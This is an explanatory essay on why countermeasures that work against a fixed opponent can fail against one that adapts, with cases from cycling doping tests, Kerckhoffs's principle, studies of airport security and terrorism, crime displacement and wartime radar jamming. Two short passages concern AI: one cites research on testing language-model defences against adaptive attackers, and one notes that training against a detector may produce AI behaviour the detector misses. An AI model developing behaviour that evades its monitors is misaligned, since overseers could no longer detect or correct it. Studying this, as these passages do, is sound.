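# Robustness and effectiveness in countermeasures: why measures that work once can fail against an opponent who adapts

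## What is the difference between a countermeasure that works and one that lasts?

A countermeasure is a measure someone takes to stop or limit what an opponent does. Examples include drug tests in sport, ciphers, vaccines, pollution limits and the filters around AI chatbots. The opponent may change its behaviour once the measure is in place, so the amount of harm the measure prevents today may not show how much it will prevent later.

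Professional cycling went through this with erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that raises the number of red blood cells and so the amount of oxygen the blood can carry. Many riders injected it in the 1990s, when no laboratory could detect it. In April 2001 the International Cycling Union (UCI), the sport's world governing body, ran its first urine tests for EPO at the Tour of Flanders, and all 40 samples came back negative. UCI's *40 years of fighting against doping* (2001) reports the result under a heading that calls the EPO "monster" vanquished, but further down the page it describes the monster only as "seriously injured".

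Forty negative samples could mean that the riders had given up EPO or that they had found a way around the test. In 2015, CIRC, a commission of inquiry into doping in cycling, published evidence suggesting that much of the sport was evading the test. Riders began to inject EPO into a vein instead of under the skin, took smaller doses more often, and went back to blood transfusions, which EPO had largely replaced. There was no test for a transfusion of a rider's own stored blood. The US Postal team switched to transfusions at the 2000 Tour de France after only a rumour that an EPO test was coming.

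Effectiveness is how much harm a countermeasure prevents given the opponent's present behaviour. Robustness is how much harm it still prevents after the opponent makes its best response, which is the action within its means that serves it best given the countermeasure. Durability is how long the effect stays above a stated level. The EPO test was effective against a rider who kept injecting the same doses in the same way. It was much less robust, because small doses and stored blood gave riders most of the benefit with little risk. Against US Postal it had no durability, because the team had changed its methods before UCI took any samples.

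The word "afford" matters in the definition of robustness because a countermeasure that only well-funded riders can pay to get around still works against the rest. Transfusing an athlete's own blood requires somebody to draw it, keep it refrigerated for weeks and put it back shortly before the race, according to *Gel card kit to detect recent homologous blood transfusion for anti-doping purpose* (2025). One rider told CIRC that he had spent more than 30,000 euros in two years on a doctor who planned and ran his whole doping programme.

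### Two measures compared

Let h(m, d) be the harm the opponent does with method m when the defender uses countermeasure d. Let m₀ be the opponent's present method, and H the harm m₀ does when there is no countermeasure.

Effectiveness = H − h(m₀, d)

Robustness = H − h(m*, d)

Here m* is the method that the opponent would pick from everything within its means, once it has taken d into account.

Suppose an opponent has two methods. Without a countermeasure, method 1 does 100 units of harm and method 2 does 50, so the opponent uses method 1. The defender can use only one of two measures. Measure A stops 95% of method 1 and 10% of method 2. Measure B stops 60% of each.

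| Harm that remains | Method 1 | Method 2 | Opponent fixed on method 1 | After the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Measure A | 5 | 45 | 5 | 45 (switches to method 2) |
| Measure B | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 (stays with method 1) |

A is far better against an opponent who never changes, because it leaves 5 units of harm while B leaves 40. Once the opponent responds, A leaves 45 and B still leaves 40, so B becomes slightly better. In the terms above, A has an effectiveness of 95 and a robustness of 55, while B scores 60 on both.

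A still prevents more than half the original harm, because the opponent has to fall back on a method that was only half as effective to begin with. A's value therefore depends on the strength of the opponent's second choice, which has nothing to do with A's design. If method 2 did 100 units of harm unopposed, A would leave 90 after the switch. If it did 40, A would leave 36 and would beat B even against an opponent who responds perfectly. The two measures break even when method 2 does a little over 44 units of harm unopposed. A trial of A against method 1 alone would return the same 5 units in every one of these cases, so the defender could not use it to determine which case is real.

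How long a measure lasts also depends on how much harm the defender wants it to prevent. In this example, both measures last indefinitely if the defender wants at least 50 units prevented. If the defender wants at least 60, B still lasts indefinitely, but A lasts only until the opponent switches, which might take a week or ten years. A short-lived measure may still be worth using for the harm it prevents in the meantime. The table assumes that the defender keeps to one measure, but a defender can also vary its measures at random so that the opponent has no fixed measure to adapt to.

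The example also simplifies by assuming that the opponent wants harm for its own sake and doesn't mind the effort of trying. Such an opponent can always stay with its present method, so the robustness figure can never be higher than the effectiveness figure. Real opponents do consider effort. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled an attacker who weighs the damage he can expect to do against the effort it takes. They represent a limited budget by giving any effort beyond it a penalty that no amount of damage could outweigh. When the defender invests more, the attacker may try harder to make up for the lower chance of success, or he may ease off because the same effort now achieves less. If he eases off, the measure prevents more than a trial against unchanged effort would suggest. Zhuang and Bier offer this as a qualitative insight rather than a basis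 for specific decisions, since the model's inputs are hard to estimate.

Cycling later adopted a measure more like B. In 2008 the UCI introduced the athlete biological passport, a record of each rider's blood values over time, which experts compare with the rider's own earlier values instead of a common limit. They look for an effect on the blood that both EPO and transfusions produce, so a rider gained little by switching from one to the other. The remaining option was to do less of both. One rider told CIRC that his doctor now limited him to transfusions of 150 to 200 millilitres, where the bags in earlier team programmes had held 500. CIRC reports that riders no longer got the old performance gains of 10 to 15%, and that small doses of EPO now gave perhaps 3 to 5%.

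If those figures are roughly right, the passport removed about two thirds of the advantage of doping even after riders had adapted to it. The figures deserve some caution, because CIRC does not explain how anyone measured the gains, and one witness put the share of riders still doping at 90% while another put it at around 20%. Still, they show why robustness is a matter of degree. The passport reduced the gains from doping without ending it, and CIRC thought this gave clean riders a chance to win.

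### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have had a rule for this problem since 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La cryptographie militaire*. He wrote that a few people who want to exchange letters for a short while can use any number of ingenious schemes, but an army needs a method that its commanders can use for an unlimited time, because they cannot change their arrangements whenever they like. The second of his six requirements for such a method is that it must not depend on secrecy, and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

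He used "secrecy" to mean the secrecy of the system's material part: its tables, code books and machines. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change, stays secret. He argued on practical grounds that, even without corrupt clerks, a code book carried by many officers could fall into enemy hands in any engagement involving one of them. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

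Kerckhoffs's principle can rule out a device that would pass an ordinary test. One example is the grille, a plate with holes that the writer lays over the paper and turns as he fills in the letters. Kerckhoffs granted that improvements by an Austrian colonel, Fleissner, seemed to have made it indecipherable, but he rejected it for use in war because it absolutely required secrecy. In present terms, he did not count the grille's effectiveness against an enemy who had never seen it.

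Some experts of Kerckhoffs's day disagreed with him, arguing that a cipher that takes three or four hours to break is good enough because orders in the field matter for only that long and the army can always change the key. Kerckhoffs found this plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages stay sensitive for much longer, such as a report from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. The delay also protects only the first message, because an enemy who has broken one dispatch can immediately read every later one in the same key. Kerckhoffs considered the ability to change keys essential, but he warned against relying on it amid the accidents of a long campaign.

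Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the stricter modern wording, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and everything else should count as public knowledge. Designers must therefore judge a system as if the opponent already has the design, though they don't have to publish it. This assumption makes the principle a test of robustness. An ordinary trial measures performance while the opponent is still ignorant of the design, but the opponent will eventually learn it. Kerckhoffs's test measures how well the system performs once the opponent knows the design. Keeping the design secret can still delay the opponent, which adds to durability, but it doesn't count as robustness.

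The key is the one permitted secret because it is small and replaceable. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the second requirement often forget the third, which demands that the correspondents be able to change the key at will. If security depended on keeping the design secret, a leak would force the army to replace its whole system instead of just the key.

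Drug testers have faced the same difficulty. A former rider told CIRC that the university clinic in Freiburg, which looked after the Telekom team, presented itself as a campaigner against doping and regularly exchanged information with the testing laboratory in Cologne. Through the clinic, the team learned how to avoid a positive result and which new tests might be coming. This knowledge weakened any test that depended on riders not knowing its limits.

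Knowing a design is of little use to an opponent who lacks the means to exploit it, so the principle leaves open how much effort a defence should withstand. Kerckhoffs asked for a system that was "materially, if not mathematically" indecipherable, and he accepted that mathematical certainty was out of reach under his conditions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply his standard to the defences of AI language models. They assume an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. They accept that many real systems are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has, but they don't consider a defence safe in this sense if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. A robustness figure therefore means little without a statement of the opponent's resources.

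### Adaptive opponents and fixed hazards

The distinction between effectiveness and robustness matters when an opponent is adaptive, meaning that it changes its behaviour in response to the countermeasure, by learning, redesign or selection. A flood does not adapt in this way. If a town builds a levee against the highest water in a century, the river does not rise further as a result. The hazard may still change with the climate or with building upstream, and the levee may push water onto a neighbour, but none of these changes is an attempt to defeat the levee. Against such a fixed hazard, effectiveness and robustness are the same number, so the best-response column of the table adds nothing, and past records remain a fair guide to the future.

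Confusing the two leads to bad decisions. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) criticise estimating the risk of terrorism with methods that engineers developed for accidents. In one of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and carries out the third attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may be ready for them and the bottom two because they will probably fail. Any ranking the experts produce will be wrong, however skilled they are, because the attacker uses it to choose.

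A defender can choose the worse defence even if the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who can carry out either of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A success against an undefended target would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the toll there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts it to 200,000 at either. A defender who relies on conventional analysis expects attack B and puts everything into defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and tries A if it would not. Defending heavily against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while defending lightly against both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

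The gap is modest, and Brown and Cox show that it depends on the details. If the attacker's research could shift the odds only slightly, he would choose B anyway and the heavy defence would be right. Still, the example shows that two defenders with the same, perfectly accurate beliefs about the odds should act differently if one faces an attacker who can research his options before choosing.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, prove a more general version of this result for a defender dividing a limited budget among many sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money where it does the most good, while a strategic opponent makes it better to spread the money so as to lower the damage at the most vulnerable site. Their proof assumes that each extra unit of money buys the same reduction in damage, which is rarely true of real defences. But the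 contrast has the same cause as the reversal between A and B, which is that an opponent who can choose will attack wherever they can still do the most harm.

Adaptive opponents differ mostly in how fast they adapt. People learn, talk to one another and act on rumours, so a cyclist or a terrorist may respond before a measure takes effect. Regulated firms redesign their products or move their activity, usually as fast as their engineering budgets allow. Because firms seek profit and the harm is a by-product, their most profitable response may be harmless or may be worse than what the regulator banned.

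Bacteria, viruses and insects can adapt to a countermeasure without planning to. A drug or pesticide kills the susceptible ones, while the few that happen to carry a resistant mutation survive and multiply, so resistance spreads over generations. AI systems can also adapt without intending to, because training adjusts their internal numbers towards whatever behaviour scores well. If a detector of bad behaviour feeds into the score, training may remove the behaviour, or it may favour versions that the detector misses.

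For opponents without foresight, "best response" means the variant that would spread fastest or score highest under the countermeasure. Selection can favor that variant only if chance produces it, either directly or through a series of workable steps. A countermeasure with a fatal gap can therefore last for decades if no variant that exploits the gap arises. A defender has much less reason to expect such luck against people who can read the design and search for the gap.

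## What do opponents do when one route is blocked?

The opponent who faced measures A and B had only one alternative and could switch to it without spending any effort or money. Real opponents usually have several alternatives, which take different amounts of effort or money, and they can also give up. A defence that closes one route mostly moves the harm elsewhere if opponents nearly always switch, but it is far more useful if many of them give up.

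*Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines how terrorist groups dealt with the technology that governments used against them. It covers the Palestinian groups fighting Israel, Jemaah Islamiyah and its affiliates in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA (PIRA) in the United Kingdom. The technology ranged from cameras and databases to blast walls, signal jammers and forensic laboratories.

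### Four ways around a defence

RAND sorts the groups' responses into four kinds. Changing working practices was usually the least demanding. All of the groups noticed that guards were looking for a certain type of person and began to send people who did not fit. RAND considers such changes the most effective response to a protected target, partly because they required so little of the group.

A group could also change its technology. At one point PIRA's bombs stopped going off as planned, and the group had no practical way to find out why. It eventually solved the problem by trial and error, which took time and effort. Not knowing how the defence worked delayed PIRA but did not stop it, which is about as much as Kerckhoffs expected from keeping a design secret.

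Opponents also moved to places where defences were weaker. When governments tried to cut off Jemaah Islamiyah's money, the group moved funds through the Philippines and Thailand, where controls were looser. PIRA shifted attacks from well-defended areas to less defended ones. Moving to another place is the most familiar form of displacement, but criminologists use the word for any shift in target, method, place or time after a defender blocks one route, so a change of weapon also counts.

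Finally, a group could attack the defence itself. In 1992 PIRA set off a very large bomb at Northern Ireland's forensic science laboratory and badly damaged it.

The groups mixed these responses. To get past border controls, Jemaah Islamiyah and its affiliates used false documents at some crossings, chose transport with weaker checks at others, and sometimes avoided official crossings.

The responses also differed widely in how much effort they took. A baseball cap was enough to defeat a street camera and any face-recognition software that the police might add to it. To get past the database that police used to check vehicles, PIRA had to prepare each car carefully, and it could not always spare the effort. Brendan Hughes, a senior member, said that the technology used against the organisation brought it "to a standstill where it could move very, very little".

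A defence may continue to burden an opponent on every operation long after the opponent has learned how to beat it. RAND describes this burden as a drag on the group. The drag on PIRA was heavier in Great Britain, where the group worked in small detached cells, than in Northern Ireland, where it had people to spare. The same countermeasure can therefore be more robust against an organisation in one place than in another.

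RAND's cases are weak evidence of how often defences fail. They come from interviews and published accounts, and RAND accepts that some technologies probably defeated these groups without leaving a public record. The groups had also lasted long enough to be worth studying, which excludes any that collapsed at their first serious obstacle. The study mostly follows a single round, in which the government introduces a technology and the group responds, but real conflicts go on for many rounds.

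### Adaptation that strengthens the opponent

RAND warns that a group that adapts successfully may become "a more potent threat" than before. One reason is that security measures remove the less capable members first and leave a more professional core. A measure can also push a group towards a weapon that nobody has a good defence against, or lead it to seek outside help. Israeli security measures, for example, gave Hamas and other Palestinian groups a reason to strengthen their ties with Hizballah, the Lebanese armed movement, whose expertise they could use for much more than getting around those measures.

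A group that learns a new method to get around a defence may end up able to do more harm than it did at the start. The defence then has negative robustness, and the defender would have done better to leave the original route open. Measures A and B could not have had this result, because the opponent already had both methods and was using the more harmful one.

RAND does not show that any of its four cases ended this way overall. Its evidence on selection is an interview with a former member of the security forces, and it describes the wider effects of the ties with Hizballah as potential. It also says that the danger does not justify inaction. The warning is best read as a reason to ask what a blocked opponent is likely to learn, and RAND includes it in its advice to planners, along with tests in which people play the attacker.

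### Airport metal detectors

As might be expected of determined and well-organised groups, all four kept looking for ways around countermeasures. We need data to tell whether blocked attackers always go elsewhere, and the most studied case is the introduction of metal detectors at airports.

Hijackings of flights from US airports rose to 39 in 1969 and fell to two in 1973 (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005, *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*). US airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. The economist William Landes later fitted a statistical model to the years up to 1972. He estimated that without mandatory screening, and with the chance of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976, on top of the 11 that took place.

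Landes counted only hijackings. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) looked at what terrorists might do instead, using quarterly figures on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. Incidents involving diplomats also fell.

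They found a similar pattern with embassies. In the long run, fortifying them reduced barricade missions and increased assassinations. Diplomats still had to leave the fortified buildings. Bocchino, in *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, a university news article about Enders's work, explains that terrorists began to attack embassy staff outside the grounds.

### How the method separates a policy from a trend

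A simple comparison of the years before and after 1973 would not prove much, because hijackings come in waves and a wave may end by itself. Enders and Sandler used intervention analysis, which estimates how attacks normally develop from one quarter to the next and then looks for a break when the policy starts. A simplified version for hijackings is

yₜ = c + a·yₜ₋₁ + b·Pₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is the number of hijackings in quarter t, c is a constant, and a is the share of the previous quarter's level that carries over into quarter t. Pₜ is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, and eₜ is chance variation. b is the immediate effect of the policy, after allowing for the carry-over from the previous quarter.

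The full effect takes time to appear because each quarter influences the next. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is −3. Compared with what would have happened otherwise, there are 3 fewer hijackings in the first quarter, 4.5 fewer in the second and 5.25 fewer in the third. The effect approaches b/(1 − a), which is −6. Studies of this kind therefore often report both a short-run and a long-run effect.

Enders and Sandler combined this with a vector autoregression, which has one equation for each type of attack. Each equation includes the recent numbers of every type. If kidnappings tended to follow hijackings even before 1973, the model accounts for that pattern, so the later kidnappings don't count as an effect of the metal detectors. Each type of attack also has its own b, and displacement shows up as a negative b for hijackings and a positive b for another type.

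The method cannot separate the effects of two changes that begin in the same quarter. Within a month of the installation of metal detectors, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, and the US aviation regulator required police at every passenger checkpoint. Dugan and colleagues therefore treat the three measures as one, and "metal detectors" in their results refers to all three. Similarly, if kidnappings rose in the 1970s for political reasons unrelated to airports, and the rise began at about the same time as these measures, it would appear in the results as displacement.

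An earlier measure shows that judging effects by timing alone can give strange results. In January 1972 the regulator ordered tighter screening of passengers on flights from US airports. Dugan and colleagues found that the rate of hijacking attempts then rose for a time on flights from the United States and fell on flights from other countries, where the order did not apply. It is hard to see how the order could have caused both changes, so chance or some other event seems more likely.

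### What the combined figures can tell

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) reviewed this research in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration. They located more than 20,000 works on terrorism but found only seven within the review's scope that evaluated a counter-terrorism measure with at least moderate rigour. Those seven contained 86 findings.

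| Measure | Outcome | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport security | Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Airport security | Other terrorism | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| Airport security | All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 0.998 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All findings together | −0.45 | −2.17 to 1.27 |

Most of the studies use quarterly periods. At first sight, the table supports the claim that airport security prevented about six hijackings a quarter and caused about seven attacks of other kinds. Enders made a similar claim. According to Bocchino, he found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex operations, such as kidnappings, with no change in the number of incidents.

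The combined figure of −0.96 cannot establish that, because it is an average of findings, not a count of attacks. Suppose hijackings fall by 6 a quarter while kidnappings and bombings each rise by 3. The total number of attacks has not changed, and the average of the three findings is zero.

That average matches the total because each kind of attack appears once among the findings. In the review, hijackings appear several times. If two studies report the same fall of 6 hijackings a quarter, and one also reports 6 more kidnappings while the other reports 6 more bombings, the four findings average zero because the fall in hijackings is counted twice. The actual total has risen by 6 attacks a quarter.

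Lum and colleagues say they pool the figures only for illustration. Most of the studies draw on the same chronologies of terrorist events and cover overlapping years, so they do not independently confirm one another. Some findings count attacks by type and others count fatal attacks, so one assassination can appear in both counts. The interval around −0.96 is also wide enough to include a useful fall in attacks. The embassy figure shows no reliable overall effect, but it combines the barricade missions that Enders and Sandler found falling with the assassinations that they found rising.

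The evidence is also old. None of it covers airport security since 2001, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices. The site rates airport screening "Promising" because it reduces hijackings. That rating measures only effectiveness. The rise in other attacks, which bears on robustness, appears further down the same page.

Even if opponents replaced each blocked attack with exactly one of another kind, the public could be better or worse off. A hijacking that ends with the passengers unhurt in Havana does less harm than an assassination, but one that ends in a crash does far more.

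### Who stopped hijacking?

Dugan and colleagues studied the same measures using data on 826 hijacking attempts around the world up to 1985, and separated the hijackers by motive. They estimated the hazard of a new attempt, which is roughly the chance that one will happen on a given day if none has happened since the last. The table converts their coefficients for the early-1973 measures into percentage changes.

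| Hijacking attempts | Number | Change in hazard after early 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| From US airports | 265 | −80% |
| From other countries | 556 | −48% |
| Diverted to Cuba | 272 | −62% |
| Not terrorist | 700 | −63% |
| Terrorist | 123 | −47%, not statistically significant |

Hijacking attempts at foreign airports also fell, so attempts did not simply move there. Metal detectors were spreading abroad during the same years, so the foreign decline may be a direct effect of those detectors rather than a spillover from American ones.

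Dugan and colleagues conclude that the measures reduced hijackings by ordinary offenders but not by terrorists. Their evidence is stronger for ordinary offenders than for terrorists. With only 123 terrorist cases, the estimate for that group is compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of about a sixth. They acknowledge that the difference between the two groups is statistically weak.

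Still, hijackings fell by 6.25 a quarter, or 25 a year, which makes a one-for-one switch harder to believe. Terrorists, as Dugan and colleagues define them, could account for a fall that large only if nearly all of their 123 hijackings took place in the few years before 1973. It seems more likely that many of the people who stopped wanted a ransom or a free trip, and those who wanted to get to Havana had no reason to kidnap an ambassador instead.

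Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, dealt with part of this problem by studying only terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. These groups had lost a route, so a change in their behaviour is better evidence of displacement than a change in terrorism as a whole. Hsu and Apel found that some of the groups' other activity increased, which is displacement, and some decreased, which is diffusion of benefits, a fall in harm beyond the targets the measure was meant to protect. This mixture appeared in the groups' choice of methods, targets and weapons.

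A measure may also reduce activities it doesn't target. An offender who doesn't know exactly where it applies may stay away from places it doesn't cover. Imitation may matter too. Dugan and colleagues found that new hijackings became more likely after several successes close together, while failed attempts had no such effect. An earlier study by Robert Holden estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts on average. If that is right, stopping one hijacker also stops some of the people who would have copied him.

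### Displacement in ordinary crime

Criminologists have far more data on this question, because burglaries and car thefts are much more common than hijackings. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make a crime harder or riskier to commit. The evaluations contained 574 observations in which a researcher could have seen displacement or diffusion. Displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 studies with enough data for closer analysis, any displacement tended to cancel only part of the gain.

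The percentages are less precise than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each case was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends treating the results as a general guide. Most of the underlying research looked for crime moving to nearby streets, an approach that would miss a burglar who turned to fraud. Only 5% of the studies examined whether offenders switched to another time of day or week, and 14% of the observations concerned a switch to other targets.

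*Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) later reviewed 43 studies of measures covering medium-sized or large areas, where offenders would have to travel further to avoid a measure. It found that displacement was not common there either.

Some offenders stop when a route is blocked, partly because much crime depends on a convenient opportunity. *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives the example of an industrial area that empties after closing time. Fences, good locks and automatic lights remove an easy target, and many offenders are expected to give up instead of looking for another. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign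 of bad luck and stopped for the day.

These findings show that blocked offenders do not always go elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about an organisation like PIRA, which planned for months and had a political aim that better security would not change.

### What predicts displacement

An opponent who meets a new countermeasure can carry on, switch to another route or stop. Let V₁ be what the old route is still worth to him, V₂ what the best alternative is worth, C the effort and expense of switching, and V₀ what he gets by stopping. He switches when V₂ − C is greater than both V₁ and V₀. None of these studies measures all four quantities, but comparing the cases suggests where opponents are likely to switch.

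Whether opponents switch to another route depends largely on how close a substitute it is. Terrorists blocked by an embassy wall have a very close substitute, because they can attack the same diplomats as they travel through the city every day. A hijacker who wanted to reach Cuba had few substitutes for an aircraft. After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, the hazard of hijackings to Cuba fell by about a third, and Dugan and colleagues found no significant change in hijackings elsewhere in the world.

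A substitute may be practical for only some opponents. RAND notes that the Tamil Tigers used satellite telephones because they knew the Sri Lankan government could not listen in. The same choice would have been dangerous for a group facing the United States. PIRA built bigger bombs to overcome stronger buildings, but the bombs also damaged the surroundings and hurt people whose support it wanted. The Tamil Tigers could have done the same but chose not to for that reason.

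An opponent who switches methods needs time to learn the new one and may fail while learning. Both the time and the risk are smaller when someone else has already learned it. RAND describes a period after each new defence when it works well because the groups have not yet found a way to counter it. That period may be very short if one group can copy another's solution. Simple changes of practice spread easily through written instructions, but methods that depend on technical skill are harder to pass on. Even dissident republican groups that drew members from PIRA had trouble reproducing some of its more advanced methods.

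How firmly the opponent holds to his aim determines whether stopping is a real option. Dugan and colleagues use a simple rule in which a crime is attractive when

p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the chance of success and the cost is what failure would bring. They estimate that the early-1973 measures reduced the chance of success for a hijacking to Cuba from 0.90 to 0.43. At 0.90, the trip had to be worth only about a ninth of the cost of failure. At 0.43 it had to be worth about a third more than that cost, which is a great deal to ask of a free flight to Havana. For hijackings from US airports in general, the chance of success fell from 0.30 to 0.05, and the benefit had to rise from a little over twice the cost of failure to 19 times.

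The rule applies much less to somebody who doesn't fear the consequences or who defines success differently. Dugan and colleagues defined a successful hijacking as one in which the hijacker reached his destination and avoided immediate arrest or death. A terrorist who wants attention may get it even if he dies. The metal detector matters to him only if it keeps him off the aircraft, and even then he can seek attention in many other places.

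A fixed aim therefore makes displacement likely only when opponents can pursue it by several methods. Terrorists can seek publicity in several ways, so Enders argued that governments should go after their money, weapons and recruits instead of guarding particular targets. Losing these would hamper every method at once and leave no obvious substitute. The reasoning is sound up to a point, but none of the seven studies in the Campbell review tested such a measure, and Jemaah Islamiyah's transfers through the Philippines and Thailand show that groups can reroute money too.

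## What have wars taught about surprise, cost and predictability?

PIRA and Jemaah Islamiyah worked around defences that governments changed slowly. In a war between states, both sides adapt, and each tries to defeat the other's new countermeasures. The military strategist Edward Luttwak built a general theory on this in his 1987 book *Strategy*, in which he claims that success in conflict provokes a reaction that ends that success.

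In *Strategy*, a talk about the revised edition of his book, Luttwak (2002) compares war with business. A firm with a good product can usually do better by making more of it, but an army that keeps repeating a winning formula reaches a "culminating point" and then starts to lose, because its victories frighten neutral countries and win new allies for the enemies it has beaten. A single weapon can also become useless through its own success. If somebody invented an anti-tank weapon that nothing could stop, he says, there would be no more tanks to use it against.

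*The Logic of War and Peace* (Hood, 2020), a review of the book, explains that a technical advance gives its owner an advantage for only a short time before the enemy counters it, while less remarkable equipment stays modestly useful for longer. Highly specialised weapons do worst, because they cannot cope with a broad range of countermeasures. Measure A was specialised in a similar way, stopping nearly all of one method and little of the other.

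Luttwak describes surprise as a period when the enemy does not react at all. In the Second World War, that period sometimes lasted only weeks.

### The radio beams

When German bombers began to attack Britain by night in 1940, darkness protected them from fighters but also made it hard for them to find their targets. To guide them, the Luftwaffe, the German air force, had prepared a radio system called Knickebein. A transmitter on the Continent sent out two overlapping beams, one carrying dots and the other dashes. In the narrow strip where they overlapped, the pilot heard a steady note, which he followed towards the target. A beam from a second transmitter crossed the first near the target and marked when the crew should release their bombs.

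The bombers picked up the beams with what looked like an ordinary receiver for landing in bad weather, so a crashed aircraft did not immediately reveal the system. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British air intelligence, worked it out from captured papers and prisoners' conversations, as he recounts in his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978). A British aircraft found the beams in June 1940, and the British began to jam them, first with adapted hospital equipment and later with transmitters that sent out their own dashes. German pilots could then no longer trust the steady note.

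The Luftwaffe's next system, X-Gerät, used higher frequencies and several crossing beams. Only a specialist unit carried it, and set fires to mark the target for the other bombers. The British built jammers for X-Gerät too, but the jammers failed to protect Coventry on 14 November 1940. According to Jones, they sent a note of the wrong pitch, which a filter in the German receivers removed. The British later corrected the pitch.

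A third system, Y-Gerät, measured how far the bomber had flown. A ground station sent out a signal, the bomber returned it, and the delay gave the distance. By early 1941 the British were ready for this. They used the BBC's television transmitter at Alexandra Palace in London to retransmit the bomber's signal, which made the German distance measurements wrong.

Y-Gerät was the most ingenious of the three beam systems, but it was useful for almost no time. By the time it appeared, the British had people, receivers and procedures for finding new beams, which they could use against whatever the Luftwaffe tried next. A defender that has to counter one attack after another may get faster at it.

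### Why Britain held back Window

Window was the British name for strips of metal foil that bombers dropped to confuse radar. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength returns a strong echo for its size, and a falling bundle of strips can look like an aircraft. The German Würzburg radar, which guided guns and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 53 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long were enough to blind it.

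British trials had shown by 1942 that Window, strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, worked, but Britain did not use it until July 1943. The first raid would leave strips on German soil, which the Germans could measure and copy. Window could also disrupt the radar that British night fighters relied on, so the commanders responsible for defending Britain wanted to wait until they had equipment that could cope with it.

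German scientists had discovered the same effect and called the foil Düppel. The Luftwaffe held it back for fear that the British would copy it, so both sides were keeping the idea secret from an enemy who already knew it.

The case for waiting weakened as the war changed. In 1941 Germany moved most of its bombers east for the invasion of the Soviet Union, while the British bomber force kept growing. By 1943 Britain had far more to gain from blinding German radar than Germany had from blinding British radar, and better British sets were on the way.

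The Royal Air Force first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It sent 791 bombers and lost 12, or 1.5%, compared with around 6% in its earlier raids on the city. The old German method, in which a ground controller steered one fighter towards one bomber, stopped working.

The Germans responded by changing how they used their fighters. Some pilots hunted by the light of searchlights and burning cities. Others followed a running commentary to the mass of bombers, then searched for targets themselves. A new airborne radar, SN-2, worked at a much longer wavelength, so the existing strips had little effect on it. On 30 March 1944 the British sent 795 bombers to Nuremberg and lost 95, about 12%. Conditions that night were unusually bad for the bombers, with moonlight and a long straight route, so the new radar does not explain the whole difference. In July 1944 a German night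 fighter carrying SN-2 landed in Suffolk by mistake, and the British began to cut longer strips.

When the Luftwaffe dropped large quantities of Düppel, its version of Window, over England in early 1944, the damage was much less than British commanders had feared. Delaying the use of Window had given Britain time to improve its radar, but it also meant that bomber crews flew for more than a year without a protection that already existed. Whether the delay was right depends on how many bombers Window would have saved in 1942 and how badly a German copy would have hurt Britain then, which nobody could measure without using Window and risking the copy.

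### Does success always end itself?

The beams and Window fit Luttwak's theory well, but cases like these suggested the theory in the first place. Echevarria (2010), in *Preparing for One War and Getting Another?*, a study for the US Army War College, argues that the theory ignores politics and the enemy's own mistakes. The Soviet army halted near the Vistula in the summer of 1944. Echevarria says that Stalin stopped it so that the Germans could crush the Warsaw uprising, whereas Luttwak's theory would attribute the halt to an advance that had outrun its strength. Success can also lead to more success, as when Romania, which had fought beside Germany, changed sides while the Soviet Union was winning. Luttwak expects victories to turn other countries against the victor.

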